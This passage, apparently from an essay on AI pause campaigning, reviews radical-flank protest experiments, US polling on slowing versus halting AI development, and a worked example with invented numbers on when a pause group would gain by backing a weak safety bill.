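Stop AI is a better match for the experiments on tactics. The radical animal rights group in the first experiment blocked the entrances to meat companies' offices, much as Stop AI has blocked OpenAI's. But that group also threw animal blood in the streets, and some of its activists advocated violence. Stop AI is committed to non-violence, so its protests would probably produce less contrast.

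Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of Britons before and after a week of disruption by the protest group Just Stop Oil. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Because this is a correlation, something else may have caused both changes.

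*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles about protests. In a British experiment about a university's cuts to sustainable catering (485 participants), the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In an American experiment about fracking (455 participants), the presence of radicals instead reduced support for the radicals themselves. American participants who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

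The largest experiment contradicts the positive results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that experiment, in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, for joining the movement and for policies such as a carbon tax. The moderate group gained no support. Six earlier American and Canadian-led experiments, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, also found that extreme protest made people identify less with the movement.

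Nylund and colleagues, however, found that extreme tactics turned people against the protesters but not against climate action in general, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). They compared reactions to a peaceful rally with reactions to a blockade and spray paint among 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. The French sample was more than ten times larger, which may be why an effect on policy appeared only there, though French people may also react differently.

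Moderates can counter the association by actively distancing themselves from radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support this way. The sponsors of a transparency bill could do the same by criticising PauseAI. That would be harder if PauseAI had publicly endorsed the bill, so a pause group that wants a weak bill to pass might sometimes help most by staying silent. This could explain some of the missing endorsements for state bills, although no pause group seems to have given it as a reason.

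This research applies only loosely to AI. Animal rights and climate change were familiar subjects, and participants could place a group on a scale from moderate to radical. Many people have never heard of a group that wants AI regulated, so PauseAI might be the first they encounter. Participants in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast more likely than it would be over months of news. Those experiments included no advertisements presenting the moderates and radicals as a single movement, which the AI industry could pay for.

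No published experiment appears to have tested whether a pause group's endorsement changes how people judge an AI bill. Such an experiment would also partly measure the wrong audience, since officials decide whether a bill becomes law. Most Californian voters supported SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, and a four-point change in public support would probably not have altered his decision.

### Slowing or stopping in opinion polls

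When polls make Americans choose between slowing AI development and stopping it, more choose slowing it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven per cent of adults wanted them to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, which is close to PauseAI's demand. A CBS News poll earlier that month, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

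Binding rules had far more support than a stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed the requirement. At least 56 per cent of adults must therefore support such standards without choosing a stop. They are likely to support an intermediate measure, but they are also the most likely to feel satisfied once it passes.

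The Future of Life Institute found more support for a pause than Quinnipiac did. In the institute's October 2025 survey, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute wants development halted, which is a reason for caution, but the question format probably explains more of the difference. The institute's respondents could support both policies, while Quinnipiac's had to pick one. If the same people answered both of the institute's questions, at least a third of them must have supported both policies, which suggests that many Americans see regulation and a pause as compatible.

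Other polls confirm the worry but don't compare the two policies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed is about right and 8 per cent said it is too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents may have had in mind an off switch for a model, like the one in SB 1047, or a government's ability to stop the whole industry, which is a much greater power.

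The Quinnipiac poll is also relevant to Soares's advice. In it, 52 per cent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A bill about bioweapons and cyberattacks therefore starts with more public sympathy than one about losing control of AI. But 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so a bill that mentioned extinction would not have seemed absurd to most people.

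None of these polls appears to include a question about whether people would still want a pause after Congress passed a safety law. Such a question would directly test whether partial measures reduce public demand for a halt.

### How much harm would a bill have to do?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing bill would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and a halt would cut it by 20 points. Each percentage point by which the bill lowers the chance of a halt would then offset 0.2 points of the bill's benefit. A pause group should therefore support the bill if it lowers the chance of a halt by less than 2.5 points, and oppose it if it lowers the chance by more.

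| Effect of the bill on the chance of a halt | Total change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Raises it by 2.5 points | Falls by 1.0 point |
| None | Falls by 0.5 points |
| Lowers it by 1 point | Falls by 0.3 points |
| Lowers it by 2.5 points | No change |
| Lowers it by 5 points | Rises by 0.5 points |

The limit depends on how much good the bill does. A transparency law that cut the risk by only 0.1 points would not be worth supporting if it lowered the chance of a halt by more than half a point. A weak law can therefore do net harm with a much smaller political side effect than a strong one, although it will probably also attract less attention and affect politics less.

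The result also depends on how likely a halt would be without the bill. Someone who thinks the chance is only 2 per cent should support the bill even if it would make a halt impossible, because 2 per cent of 20 points is 0.4, less than the bill's own benefit of 0.5. If the chance were 10 per cent, ControlAI's lower estimate of its own success, the bill would have to reduce that chance by a quarter, or 2.5 points, to reach the limit. The limit falls to about 2.3 points if the bill does no further good once a halt is in force.

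One state's transparency law seems unlikely to reduce the chance of an international halt by a quarter. A federal law that barred states from acting for years might come closer, especially if Congress then considered the subject closed. These are judgements, with almost no evidence to check them against. No government has ever halted frontier AI, so nobody can compare how often halts follow weak laws with how often they follow no laws at all.

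Researchers would struggle to detect an effect this small with survey experiments, even in public opinion. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2.5-point change in the share of people who support a pause, they would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups. The French experiment on climate protest had 8,001 people, divided among a control group and four kinds of protest. A 2.5-point change in public support for a halt also might not change the chance that governments order one by the same amount.

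Campaigners could use their own lobbying to test whether asking for a smaller measure makes politicians more or less willing to consider a larger one. PauseAI US, for example, could choose congressional offices at random, ask half of them for a treaty first and the other half only for the testing bill, and then record which members took any public action on AI over the next year. With 535 members of Congress, the trial would detect only a large difference.
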